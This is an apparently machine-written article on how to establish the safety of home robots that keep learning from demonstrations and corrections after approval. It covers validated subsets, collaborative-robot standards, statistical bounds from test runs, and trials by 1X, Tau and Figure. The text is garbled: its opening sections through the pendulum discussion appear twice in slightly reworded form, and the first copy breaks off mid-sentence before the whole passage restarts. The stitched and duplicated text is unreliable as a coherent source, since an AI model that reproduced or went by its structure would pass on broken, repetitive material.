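# Safe robot learning from human demonstrations and corrections

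## How robots are taught after they are first approved

Robot learning from demonstration is a way of teaching a robot a new skill by showing it the task instead of programming it. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms from a distance, and a training procedure turns the recordings into a controller that can do the task alone. People who can't program can teach a robot this way, and they can keep teaching it after the manufacturer has tested, approved and sold it. This makes the robot's safety hard to establish, because whoever approved it examined it on particular tasks in particular surroundings, and every later round of teaching makes it differ, slightly or greatly, from the robot they examined.

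### The policy and its teachers

The learned part of such a robot is its policy, the function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movement. This can be written *a* = π(*x*), where *x* stands for the latest camera images, joint positions and instruction, π for the policy and *a* for the movement command. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements. Pretraining gives them broad knowledge of everyday objects, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Physical AI*, against expecting too much from that knowledge, because a robot that recognises an unfamiliar cup may still be unable to work out how to grip it.

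People teach the robot through demonstrations and corrections. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, usually by steering the robot, and training adjusts the policy until it copies what the person did. A correction is human input that changes what the robot is doing during a run, such as a push on the arm or a spoken "slower". If the person takes control from the policy for part of the run, the correction is called an intervention. Corrections happen in situations that the policy has led the robot into, so they contain information missing from demonstrations, which usually begin in a situation the teacher has arranged.

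Retraining means running the training procedure again with the new recordings included, which changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary operation, in which new observations affect the robot's next action but don't change the weights. Because retraining changes the weights, it can affect every later action. They add that a robot may also store records or skills in memory and reuse them, so its behaviour can change between retrainings even when its weights don't, which matters for safety testing.

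The usual reason to retrain is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists new objects and users among its causes, along with changes in the robot's own body, such as worn joints and drifting sensors. A policy can therefore get worse even when the robot's surroundings stay the same. According to the survey, developers of most humanoids still train a policy once and then freeze it, and its performance can decline as the world around it changes.

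### Once round the loop

The maker of a hypothetical kitchen robot has approved it only to carry empty plastic cups from the table to a shelf, at no more than 0.25 metres per second and with nobody within one metre.

After approval, the maker installs the robot in a home, where the owner or a remote operator supervises it. If the gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it, for example, the operator takes over, completes the grasp and hands control back. The robot stores the camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands. The maker collects such recordings from many homes and periodically retrains the policy on them. The maker must then test this candidate policy and decide whether to approve it before sending it to the homes, where supervision and data collection start again.

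Nguyen and colleagues describe the same arrangement as two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts with its policy held fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience produces a proposed update, which must pass a check before it takes effect. Gao and colleagues put a similar check between training and release, and they treat release as a separate step from activating the new policy on any given robot. Both surveys describe how such a system should work, but Nguyen and colleagues find that existing systems have no explicit rule to stop an update from removing an ability on which safety depends.

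### What an approval covers

The policy stays fixed between updates, so each version can be tested. The validated subset is the set of tasks, objects, surroundings and operating limits for which somebody has tested a given version of the robot and judged it safe enough. This can be written as a claim with three terms, (π₁, *T*, *C*), meaning that the evidence supports judging policy version π₁ safe enough for every task in *T* under every condition in *C*. For the kitchen robot, *T* contains one task, and *C* contains the plastic cups, the kitchen, the speed limit and the empty metre of floor. If the robot keeps a memory that affects its actions, the version has to include that memory too.

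If any of the three terms changes, the claim no longer covers the robot. The change may not have made the robot dangerous, but the tests no longer show whether it has.

Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a result of roughly this form in September 2026, although it measured success rather than safety. Gulf News's *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company ran a fixed version of its Helix 2.5 model on each of three tasks (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds) in 30 homes that had contributed no training data. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without the company's pretraining on human behaviour. These are Figure's own numbers, without independent peer review. Even if accurate, they apply only to that version, those chores and similar homes, and not to the next version or to other chores such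 as washing up.

A robot "doing something new" can mean three different changes, which are often confused. First, the owner may teach the kitchen robot a new task, which changes *T*. Second, the conditions may change while the task stays the same. The robot still carries empty cups to the shelf, but the owner has bought a glossy worktop that interferes with its cameras, or a toddler has wandered to within half a metre. This can happen without anyone deciding on it or noticing. Third, the policy may change while the task and conditions stay the same. After retraining, the robot carries the same cups across the same empty kitchen, but π₂ now controls the arm, and every test result on file came from π₁. This last change is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the room looks different. It matters because one network usually holds many skills, and training one can disturb another.

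Suppose the owner teaches the kitchen robot to carry a mug of hot tea to someone in an armchair. She carefully steers the arm through the task twenty times and spills nothing. The maker adds her recordings to the data for the next retraining.

A full mug of tea is heavier than an empty plastic cup, and the tea sloshes when the arm speeds up or stops. If the robot drops the mug, it may scald someone. The recipient also sits well inside the one-metre limit, so the robot cannot complete the task without breaking a condition of its approval. The speed limit of 0.25 metres per second may still apply but give little protection, because even a slow arm can spill the tea if it stops abruptly. Retraining the policy also makes the evidence about empty cups out of date, even though the owner did not intend to change that skill.

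### An assessment that expects a finished task

Safety researchers anticipated this conflict before VLAs existed. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) discusses "robotic co-workers", factory robots that share a workspace with people and learn from them. Older industrial robots were easier to assess, because a factory could cage the robot and then only had to show that the cage worked. A robotic co-worker cannot do its job inside a cage, so assessors have to examine the robot and the task.

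A draft of TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's technical specification for collaborative robots, describes how experts should assess and reduce the risks of a robot working with people. They identify the task that the human and robot share, list its foreseeable hazards, estimate the risk from each, and derive limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from people. Where a risk remains too high, they add protective measures or redesign the tools, the workplace or the task itself. The procedure requires the hardware, software, workplace and task description to be final before the robot is deployed, and it relies on experts to foresee and counter every hazardous condition in advance.

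In learning from demonstration, the operator defines the task, which Eder and colleagues judged to be "inherently at odds" with the draft. The operator now decides what the robot will do, but has no training in hazard analysis and is also the person the assessment was meant to protect. In the kitchen, somebody chose the values of 0.25 metres per second and one metre with empty plastic cups in mind. After the tea lesson, the robot still uses the first value, even though the reasoning behind it no longer applies.

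Eder and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that a robot may not carry tea safely even if it learned from its owner's safe demonstration. They cite a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Schaal had a robot learn to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the human's because the two hands were built differently and gripped the pendulum differently, which changed the dynamics of the task. Eder and colleagues expect such differences to grow with the physical difference between teacher and learner. An assessor who has passed the demonstration may therefore still have to assess the learned motion.

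That evidence is thin for the weight it carries, and it fits today's home robots only in part. An operator who steers the robot's own arms records motions that this body can make, so much of the mismatch between bodies disappears. I would not count that as a rescue of the inference, though

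## How robots are taught after they are first approved

Robot learning from demonstration teaches a robot a new skill by showing it the task instead of programming it. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, and a training procedure turns the recordings into a controller that can do the task alone. People with no programming skill can teach a robot this way, and they can continue after the manufacturer has tested, approved and sold it. This makes the robot's safety hard to establish, because the manufacturer tested it on particular jobs in particular surroundings, and each later round of teaching changes it, slightly or a great deal.

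### The policy and its teachers

The learned part of such a robot is its policy, the function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movement. This can be written as *a* = π(*x*), where *x* is the latest camera images, joint positions and instruction, π is the policy and *a* is the movement command. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. Pretraining familiarises them with a wide range of everyday objects, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn against expecting too much from this in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, since a robot may recognise an unfamiliar cup and still lack a workable way to grip it.

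People teach robots through demonstrations and corrections. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, usually by steering the robot, and training adjusts the policy until it copies what the person did. A correction is human input that changes what the robot is doing during a run, such as a push on the arm or a spoken "slower". A correction in which the person takes control from the policy for part of the run is called an intervention. Corrections can hold information that demonstrations lack, because they are made in situations that the policy's mistakes have led to, while demonstrations usually begin in a situation that the teacher has arranged.

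Retraining means running the training procedure again with the new recordings included. This changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so can change every later action. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary operation, in which new observations affect the robot's next action but don't change the weights. They also note that a robot may store records or skills in memory and reuse them. Its behaviour can therefore change between retrainings while the weights stay the same, which matters for safety testing.

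The usual reason to retrain is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, that its causes include new objects, new users, and changes in the robot's own body, such as worn parts and drifting sensors. A policy can therefore get worse even when the robot's surroundings stay the same. They also report that developers of most humanoids still train a policy once and then freeze it, and that its performance can decline as conditions change.

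### Once round the loop

The maker of a hypothetical kitchen robot has approved it for one job, carrying empty plastic cups from the table to a shelf at no more than 0.25 metres per second, with nobody within one metre.

The maker installs the approved robot in a home, where the owner or a remote operator supervises it. If the gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it, for example, the operator takes over, completes the grasp and hands control back, while the robot records the camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands. The maker collects these recordings from many homes and periodically retrains the policy on them. The maker must then test this candidate policy and decide whether to approve it before sending it to the homes, where supervision and data collection start again.

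Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as two loops running at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts with its policy held fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience produces a proposed update, which must pass a check before it takes effect. Gao and colleagues put a similar check between training and release, and they treat releasing a new policy as a separate step from switching it on in any given robot. Both surveys describe how such a system should work, but Nguyen and colleagues find that existing systems have no explicit rule to stop an update from losing an ability on which safety depends.

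### What an approval covers

Because the policy stays fixed between updates, each version can be tested. The validated subset is the tasks, objects, surroundings and operating limits for which somebody has tested a given version of the robot and judged it safe enough. This can be written as a claim (π₁, *T*, *C*), which means that the evidence supports the judgement that policy version π₁ is safe enough for every task in *T* under every condition in *C*. For the kitchen robot, *T* contains one task, and *C* contains the plastic cups, the kitchen, the speed limit and the empty metre of floor. If the robot keeps a memory that affects its actions, the version has to include that memory.

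If any of the three terms changes, the claim no longer covers the robot. The robot may not have become dangerous, but the tests can no longer show whether it has.

Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a result of roughly this form in September 2026, although it measured success rather than safety. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company tested a fixed version of its Helix 2.5 model on each of three tasks (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds) in 30 homes that were not in the training data. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without the company's pretraining on human behaviour. These are Figure's own numbers and have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if they are accurate, they apply only to that version, those tasks and similar homes, so they don't establish a success rate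 for the next version or for another chore such as washing up.

People often use "doing something new" to describe three different changes to a robot's work. First, the owner may teach the kitchen robot a new task, which changes *T*. Second, the conditions may change while the task stays the same. The robot still carries empty cups to the shelf, but the owner has bought a glossy worktop that confuses its cameras, or a toddler has wandered to within half a metre. This can happen without anyone deciding on it or noticing it. Third, the policy may change while the task and conditions stay the same. After retraining, the robot carries the same cups across the same empty kitchen, but π₂ now controls the arm, and every test result on file came from π₁. This change is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the room looks different. It matters because one network often holds many skills, and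 teaching it one can disturb another.

Suppose the owner teaches the kitchen robot to carry a mug of hot tea to someone in an armchair. She carefully steers the arm through the task twenty times and spills nothing. The maker adds her recordings to the data for the next retraining.

The new task brings new conditions. A full mug is heavier than a plastic cup, and its contents slosh when the arm speeds up or stops. Dropping the tea may scald someone, whereas a dropped empty cup only needs picking up. The recipient also sits well inside the one-metre limit, so the robot cannot finish the job without breaking a condition of its approval. The speed limit of 0.25 metres per second may still apply but give little protection, because even a slow arm can spill the tea if it stops abruptly. Once the retrained policy is installed, the evidence about empty cups is also out of date, even though the owner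 never meant to change that skill.

### An assessment that expects a finished task

Safety researchers described this conflict well before VLAs existed. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) wrote about "robotic co-workers", factory robots that share a workspace with people and learn from them. Older industrial robots were easier to assess because a factory could keep them behind a barrier and then only had to show that the barrier worked. A co-worker cannot do its job behind a barrier, so assessors have to examine the robot and the task.

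TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization was then drafting, set out a procedure for assessing and reducing risk. Experts identify the task that human and robot share, list its foreseeable hazards, estimate the risk from each, and derive limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from people. Where a risk remains too high, they add protective measures or redesign the tools, the workplace or the task itself. The procedure requires the hardware, software, workplace and task description to be final before deployment, and it relies on experts to foresee and counter every hazardous condition in advance.

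Learning from demonstration lets the operator define the task, which Eder and colleagues judged to be "inherently at odds" with the draft's approach. The operator now decides what the robot will do, but is also the person the assessment should protect, and in a home is unlikely to know anything about hazard analysis. In the kitchen, somebody chose the figures of 0.25 metres per second and one metre with empty plastic cups in mind. After the tea lesson, the speed figure stays the same even though the reasoning behind it no longer applies.

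Even if the owner demonstrates a safe way of carrying tea, a robot that copies her may not carry it safely, according to Eder and colleagues. They cite a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Schaal had a robot learn to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the human's because the two hands were built differently and gripped the pendulum differently, which changed the dynamics of the task. The more the teacher and learner differ physically, the more likely such departures become. An assessor who has approved the demonstration may therefore have to assess the learned motion as well.

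A test on a single pendulum is weak evidence, and it applies only partly to today's home robots. An operator who steers the robot's own arms records motions that the robot can make, so much of the mismatch disappears. The conclusion still holds because the policy only approximates its recordings and has to act in situations that no recording contains.

People hand things over at different speeds depending on the object, such as a glass of water or a hot bowl of soup, and on the receiver. The receiver may take a slow approach as a warning to be careful or as reluctance to let go. A policy that copies the owner's pace for every receiver could therefore mislead one of them just as the object changes hands.

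Eder and colleagues suggest doing part of the assessment while the robot is running. They borrow John Rushby's idea of "just-in-time certification", in which engineers write the safety requirements in a form that a computer can check and use them to derive a monitor that blocks violations. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, not the huge number of things it might do. But someone must have written a requirement about hot liquids near people before the owner decides to teach the robot to make tea. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and they admit that they raise more questions than they answer.

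### Robots already learning in homes

1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch statement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, and that it would gain abilities with every software update. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, but early owners get only "basic autonomy". For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner books a 1X "Expert" to guide the robot remotely, which gets the chore done and helps NEO learn.

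SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the Expert is a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset who cannot connect until the owner has scheduled the session and let them in. Coloured lights on the robot's head show that a human is controlling it. 1X does not allow any cooking at the start. In the terms used above, such a session is closer to a demonstration than an intervention, because it is scheduled in advance rather than prompted by a mistake the policy has just made. Each session also improves NEO's base model, unless the owner forbids 1X to use the data. An owner who has taught the robot nothing can therefore still receive a policy changed by sessions in other people's homes.

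It is unclear how many customers' kitchens that means. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that 1X was still taking pre-orders in autumn 2026, with US deliveries due to start within the year. According to SMARTmania, the factory started production at the end of April, and the company gave its own staff priority for the first robots, to try out at home.

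The safety figures on 1X's product page describe the robot's body: soft padding, covered joints, and a head injury criterion (a measure of how badly a blow would injure someone's head) below 250. Retraining the policy does not change these properties, which is an advantage of building safety into the hardware. The figures do not cover what the robot is carrying. The hardware can also move much faster than a cautious approval would allow. Its listed hand speed is 8 metres per second, 32 times the kitchen robot's limit.

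Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, hires out its humanoids as cleaners by the hour. The service opened in late July 2026, and *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that the robots had cleaned more than 50 apartments by early September. Accounts differ on who controls them. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. Tau's own terms, quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), state, "A person is controlling it." Tau's terms deserve more weight, and they agree with PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, which reports that the operator drives the robot while AI helps with balance and motor control. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs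 or where to vacuum.

An hour of cleaning is one long demonstration. According to The Gadgeteer, Tau logs video from the head and wrists, depth data, telemetry and every motion input from the operator. A policy can learn from these records which action goes with which observation. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes the company as saying of the video, "It is the training data." Customers cannot decline the recording. They can ask Tau to delete it, but the company concedes that it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it. That concession is about privacy, but it also applies to safety. If a model has learned an operator's careless shortcut, deleting the video does not remove the shortcut from the weights, so the maker has to retrain without the video and test the result.

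For now, people provide most of the protection. An adult must stay in the home, anyone present can stop the visit, and the operator can make the robot lie down on the floor and shut down. Koch expects to phase the operators out around 2028 or 2029, though he told CBS News that the company is "not entirely sure" where the limits are. While an operator drives the robot, the operator's judgement takes the place of a validated subset, but a robot without a driver needs written limits backed by evidence. One of Tau's competitors, Gatsby, already sells cleaning visits in the same city with no live operator, according to PYMNTS.

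## Defining and testing the validated subset

The claim (π₁, *T*, *C*) is too vague to test. "The kitchen" could mean a bright room with a dry floor or a dim one with a puddle by the sink, and a robot that copes with one may not cope with the other. Before anyone tests the robot, its maker has to replace each term with something measurable, then identify what could hurt someone at that value.

### Writing the limits down

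A usable specification has entries for the task, the objects, the surroundings, the people present, and the robot's speed, force and reach. Each entry needs its own hazard analysis and a description of how the robot is kept within the limit. According to the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a risk assessment under ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, must also identify foreseeable misuse. The tea lesson is foreseeable for a robot that learns from its owner, so the analysis should include it even though the approval does not cover it.

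For the kitchen robot, the specification might look like this (all values are invented):

| Entry | Approved value | Main hazard | What holds the robot to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Lift one cup from the table, set it on the shelf, let go | Someone slips on a dropped cup | The menu offers no other job |
| Object | Empty plastic cup, 6–9 cm wide, at most 50 g | A heavier object slips, or its contents spill | A wrist sensor weighs each object |
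| Surroundings | Dry, level floor; matte worktop; normal room lighting | The cameras misjudge where the cup is | A light check at the start; nothing for the worktop |
| People | Nobody within 1 m | The arm strikes or traps someone | A range sensor stops the arm |
| Speed | At most 0.25 m/s at the hand | A harder blow and a longer stop | The motor controller |
| Force | At most 10 N of grip | Trapped fingers | The motor controller |
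| Reach | At most 0.8 m from the base | The arm reaches the hob | Stops on the joints |

The object entry blocks the tea lesson even though it has no rule about tea. A full mug weighs perhaps 600 grams, so the wrist sensor would reject it whatever the policy had learned. A limit on a physical quantity can catch a hazard that nobody thought of, but only by luck. For example, if the plastic cup weighs 15 grams, the same 50-gram limit allows 35 grams of hot coffee.

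The worktop entry is weaker because no sensor enforces it. The maker can tell the owner to avoid glossy surfaces, can test the robot on them and widen the entry to include them, or can fit a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations during use. Otherwise, the robot will be operating outside its validated subset if the owner installs a glossy worktop.

### Limits on distance and contact

The one-metre and 0.25-metre-per-second entries need a derivation, and TS 15066, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, provides a method. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, it covers three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle, so such robots usually work without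 fences.

For separation monitoring, the minimum distance is the ground that person and robot can cover towards each other before the arm has stopped, plus a margin:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *m*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is its reaction time, *t*ₛ is its stopping time, *d*ₛ is the distance it travels while braking, and *m* is an allowance for sensor error and for a hand that passes the sensor undetected. Suppose the kitchen robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.2, with an allowance of 0.4 metres. In those 0.3 seconds, the person can cover 0.48 metres and the robot about 0.05. Adding the allowance gives 0.93 metres, which the maker rounds up to one metre.

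A robot carrying tea has to brake gently to avoid spilling it. If the robot takes a full second to stop, the same formula gives about 2.3 metres. The risk of a spill more than doubles the distance the robot should keep, even though it has to hand the mug to someone.

Force limiting looks like the natural alternative for a handover. TS 15066 gives limits for each region of the body, as a force and as a pressure. The force limit for steady pressing is 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) on the chest or hand and 65 newtons on the face. The limits double for a brief blow from which the person can recoil, except on the head. The specification models such a blow as a collision with a spring, which gives a peak force of

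*F* = *v*√(*μk*)

where *v* is the closing speed, *k* is the stiffness of the body region and *μ* combines the masses of robot and body region. If the kitchen robot's moving parts weigh 10 kilograms, a blow to a stationary person's chest at 0.25 metres per second comes to about 84 newtons with an empty cup in the gripper and 88 with a full mug. Both are far below the 280 newtons allowed for a brief blow. By this measure, tea is almost as safe as an empty cup, because the formula describes a blow and takes no account of heat. A maker could meet every contact limit in the specification and still scald someone.

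ISO has since absorbed TS 15066 into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report. IBF Solutions says the content is in part 2, which covers complete applications rather than the bare arm. That suits the tea problem, since the danger comes from the arm and its load together. The new part 2 includes clauses on assessing the risk of contact between an operator and the application's moving parts, and on payload, temperature and hazardous substances (ISO, 2025).

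*ISO 10218-2* (2025) helps only indirectly with a home robot because it is a standard for industrial robots. Its scope, as listed by Singapore Standards eShop, excludes several uses, including medical ones and healthcare of a person. The kitchen robot's maker can borrow the formulas, but conformity with a factory standard would not show that the robot is safe around a toddler. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

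### Scoring safety apart from success

Testers usually score a run by whether the robot finished the task. A safety test needs a separate score for whether the robot broke any limit or hurt anyone during the run, because a robot can finish the task and still violate a limit. For example, the kitchen robot might put the cup on the shelf after swinging its arm ten centimetres from a child's face. It might also fail the task because it stopped when someone walked in, as the specification requires.

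A maker who looks only at task success can choose the more dangerous policy. For example, one version might finish 98 of 100 runs by carrying on when people approach, while another stops for them and finishes 90. The first has the higher success rate, and a time limit on each run would widen its lead. The tester should therefore record the closest approach to a person, the peak force and the peak acceleration in every run, including successful ones. Below, "failure" means a violation of the safety conditions, except where task success is mentioned.

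### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose the robot violates its limits with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a streak becomes, and at some value of *p* its probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

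The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. This means that a robot with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. It does not mean that the robot fails once in 100 runs, or that it has a 95% chance of being safe.

A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs 473 runs in total, with no second violation, to bring it back to 1%.

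Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm and on how often the robot works. At that rate, a robot that carries 20 cups a day would violate a limit every five days on average. This may be tolerable if the violation is a dropped plastic cup, but not if it is a scald. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a violation, which takes 500 hours at a minute each. Even at 1 in 10,000, a thousand homes with 20 runs a day each would see a total of two violations a day on average.

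Market Business News reports that Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours at a BMW plant in 2025, or roughly one every 50 seconds. At that pace, a maker could collect 30,000 runs in about 420 hours, about a third of the time Figure 02 worked. But the robot repeated one task in one place, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions.

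The bound assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent, and tests in kitchens can easily violate this assumption. If the maker performs ten runs in each of 30 kitchens, and failures come mainly from features of a kitchen such as its worktop, then the ten runs in one kitchen largely repeat each other. In the extreme case, the 300 runs amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

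The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will be used. Suppose that in one of every 20 runs in homes the cup lies on its side, and the robot always crushes such cups. The true failure rate is then at least 5%. If the engineers tested only upright cups, more trials would reduce the uncertainty from chance but would never reveal these failures.

A third way to spoil the result is to keep testing until a policy passes. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the maker trains and tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Frequent retraining can create this problem even when the maker doesn't intend to cheat, if the maker discards the candidates that failed and publishes only the record of the one that passed.

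### Getting more from fewer trials

Few laboratories can carry out 30,000 physical runs per policy, so statisticians and roboticists have looked for ways to learn more from each one. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent et al., 2024) presents a method for policies trained by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The method computes a lower bound on a policy's performance from a small number of rollouts (complete runs of the policy). The user chooses the confidence level and how tight the bound should be, and the method uses as few rollouts as possible to meet those requirements. Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds in simulated manipulation tasks, measured how far a policy on a real robot generalised to new surroundings, and compared two policies outside their training conditions.

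Their method can also bound a whole distribution of performance, which is useful when the score is a quantity instead of a pass or fail. A tester who records the peak acceleration of every run may want to know how often it exceeds any given value, because nobody yet knows which value spills tea. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, implies that after 300 runs the true share of runs above any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most about seven percentage points, with 95% confidence for all thresholds at once. If the tester had fixed one threshold in advance and seen no run above it, the bound on the true share would have been 1%, which is a good reason to write the specification first.

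The bound still applies only to environments like those sampled. Vincent and colleagues note that distribution shift can cause performance to change unpredictably after deployment.

People can bias a test too. An operator who hopes the new policy will do better may put the cup in a slightly easier place. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes how Toyota Research Institute guarded against this when it compared large behaviour models, which are single policies trained on many manipulation tasks, with policies trained on one task each. The trials were blind, so that knowing which policy was running could not affect how people handled or judged them. They were also randomised, so that fading daylight or a wearing gripper did not affect one policy more than the other. In simulation and on real robots, pretraining on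 many tasks made policies more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

This supports using large shared models, but it only shows relative performance. A policy can clearly outperform another and still fail far too often to carry hot objects safely.

Comparisons also need more trials than people expect. A tester needs about 435 runs of each policy to tell a 95% success rate from a 90% one, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference seems clear raises the risk of a false alarm. If a tester applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of declaring a difference between two identical policies rises to about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) proposes a sequential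 test, which sets a stricter standard at each check to keep the total risk of a false alarm within its limit. The tester can then stop early when one policy is plainly better and continue when the two are close.

### How far a result carries to new conditions

In simulation, researchers can easily run large numbers of trials and change one condition at a time. LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, has become a common test for VLAs, and the best models now score close to the maximum on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on these tasks while varying seven conditions: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the models were especially sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the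 robot's starting position.

The kitchen robot's specification above is therefore incomplete, because it has no entry for camera alignment. An owner who dusts the robot's head could turn a camera by a few degrees, and the cups, the speed and the floor would all still be as approved.

Fei and colleagues also found that rewording the instruction made little difference. Their further experiments showed that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. The task is often obvious from a LIBERO scene, so a policy can score well without using the instruction. In a kitchen with a cup and a mug on the table, the same policy might carry the wrong one. To find this fault, a tester has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

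Newer models do better, though unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 98.3% of trials with changed lighting and 93.3% with changed backgrounds, but in only 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting position. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) greatly reduced the problems caused by visual changes, but language and starting position remained separate weaknesses. An average over the seven categories would hide these differences. For the maker of a kitchen robot that people bump into, the result for starting position matters more than the result for lighting.

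*See What Matters* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus divides its seven kinds of change into 21 components and sorts tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four leading models completed them. The levels therefore reflect what was difficult for those four models, and a new policy may fail on other tasks.

Passing a test at the most severe level of a change does not guarantee that a policy will pass at milder levels. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives results for a version of the GR00T N1.7 model at three levels of severity. Success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors in the reported position of the robot's hand grew. With distracting objects in the scene, however, success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the most severe. *LIBERO-MOR* marks such reversals in its results.

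A maker cannot test every combination of conditions. Seven conditions at three levels each make 2,187 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each would take about 656,000 runs without a failure, or 15 months of continuous testing at one minute per run. Narrowing the specification reduces the testing required. If the maker approves only one lighting range and fixes the robot's starting position, the number of combinations falls to 243.

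### Figure's 30 homes

Simulated kitchens leave out much of what makes real ones hard, so Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes matter even though the company ran them itself. Its comparison of 56% with 9% is a summary of 420 trials per policy. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the company's announcement, gives the counts:

| Task | Without pretraining on human behaviour | With it |
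|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The first total is 8.3%, so the company's 9% slightly overstates the weaker policy's performance. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval around the 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. But the trials came from only 30 homes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

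The design avoided several of the problems described above. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed its scoring rules before the trials began, had evaluators work blind, and used no evaluation data to choose which version of the policy to test. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model, with human review, checked that none of them had appeared in the task training data. Both policies had the same architecture and task data, so pretraining probably explains the gap.

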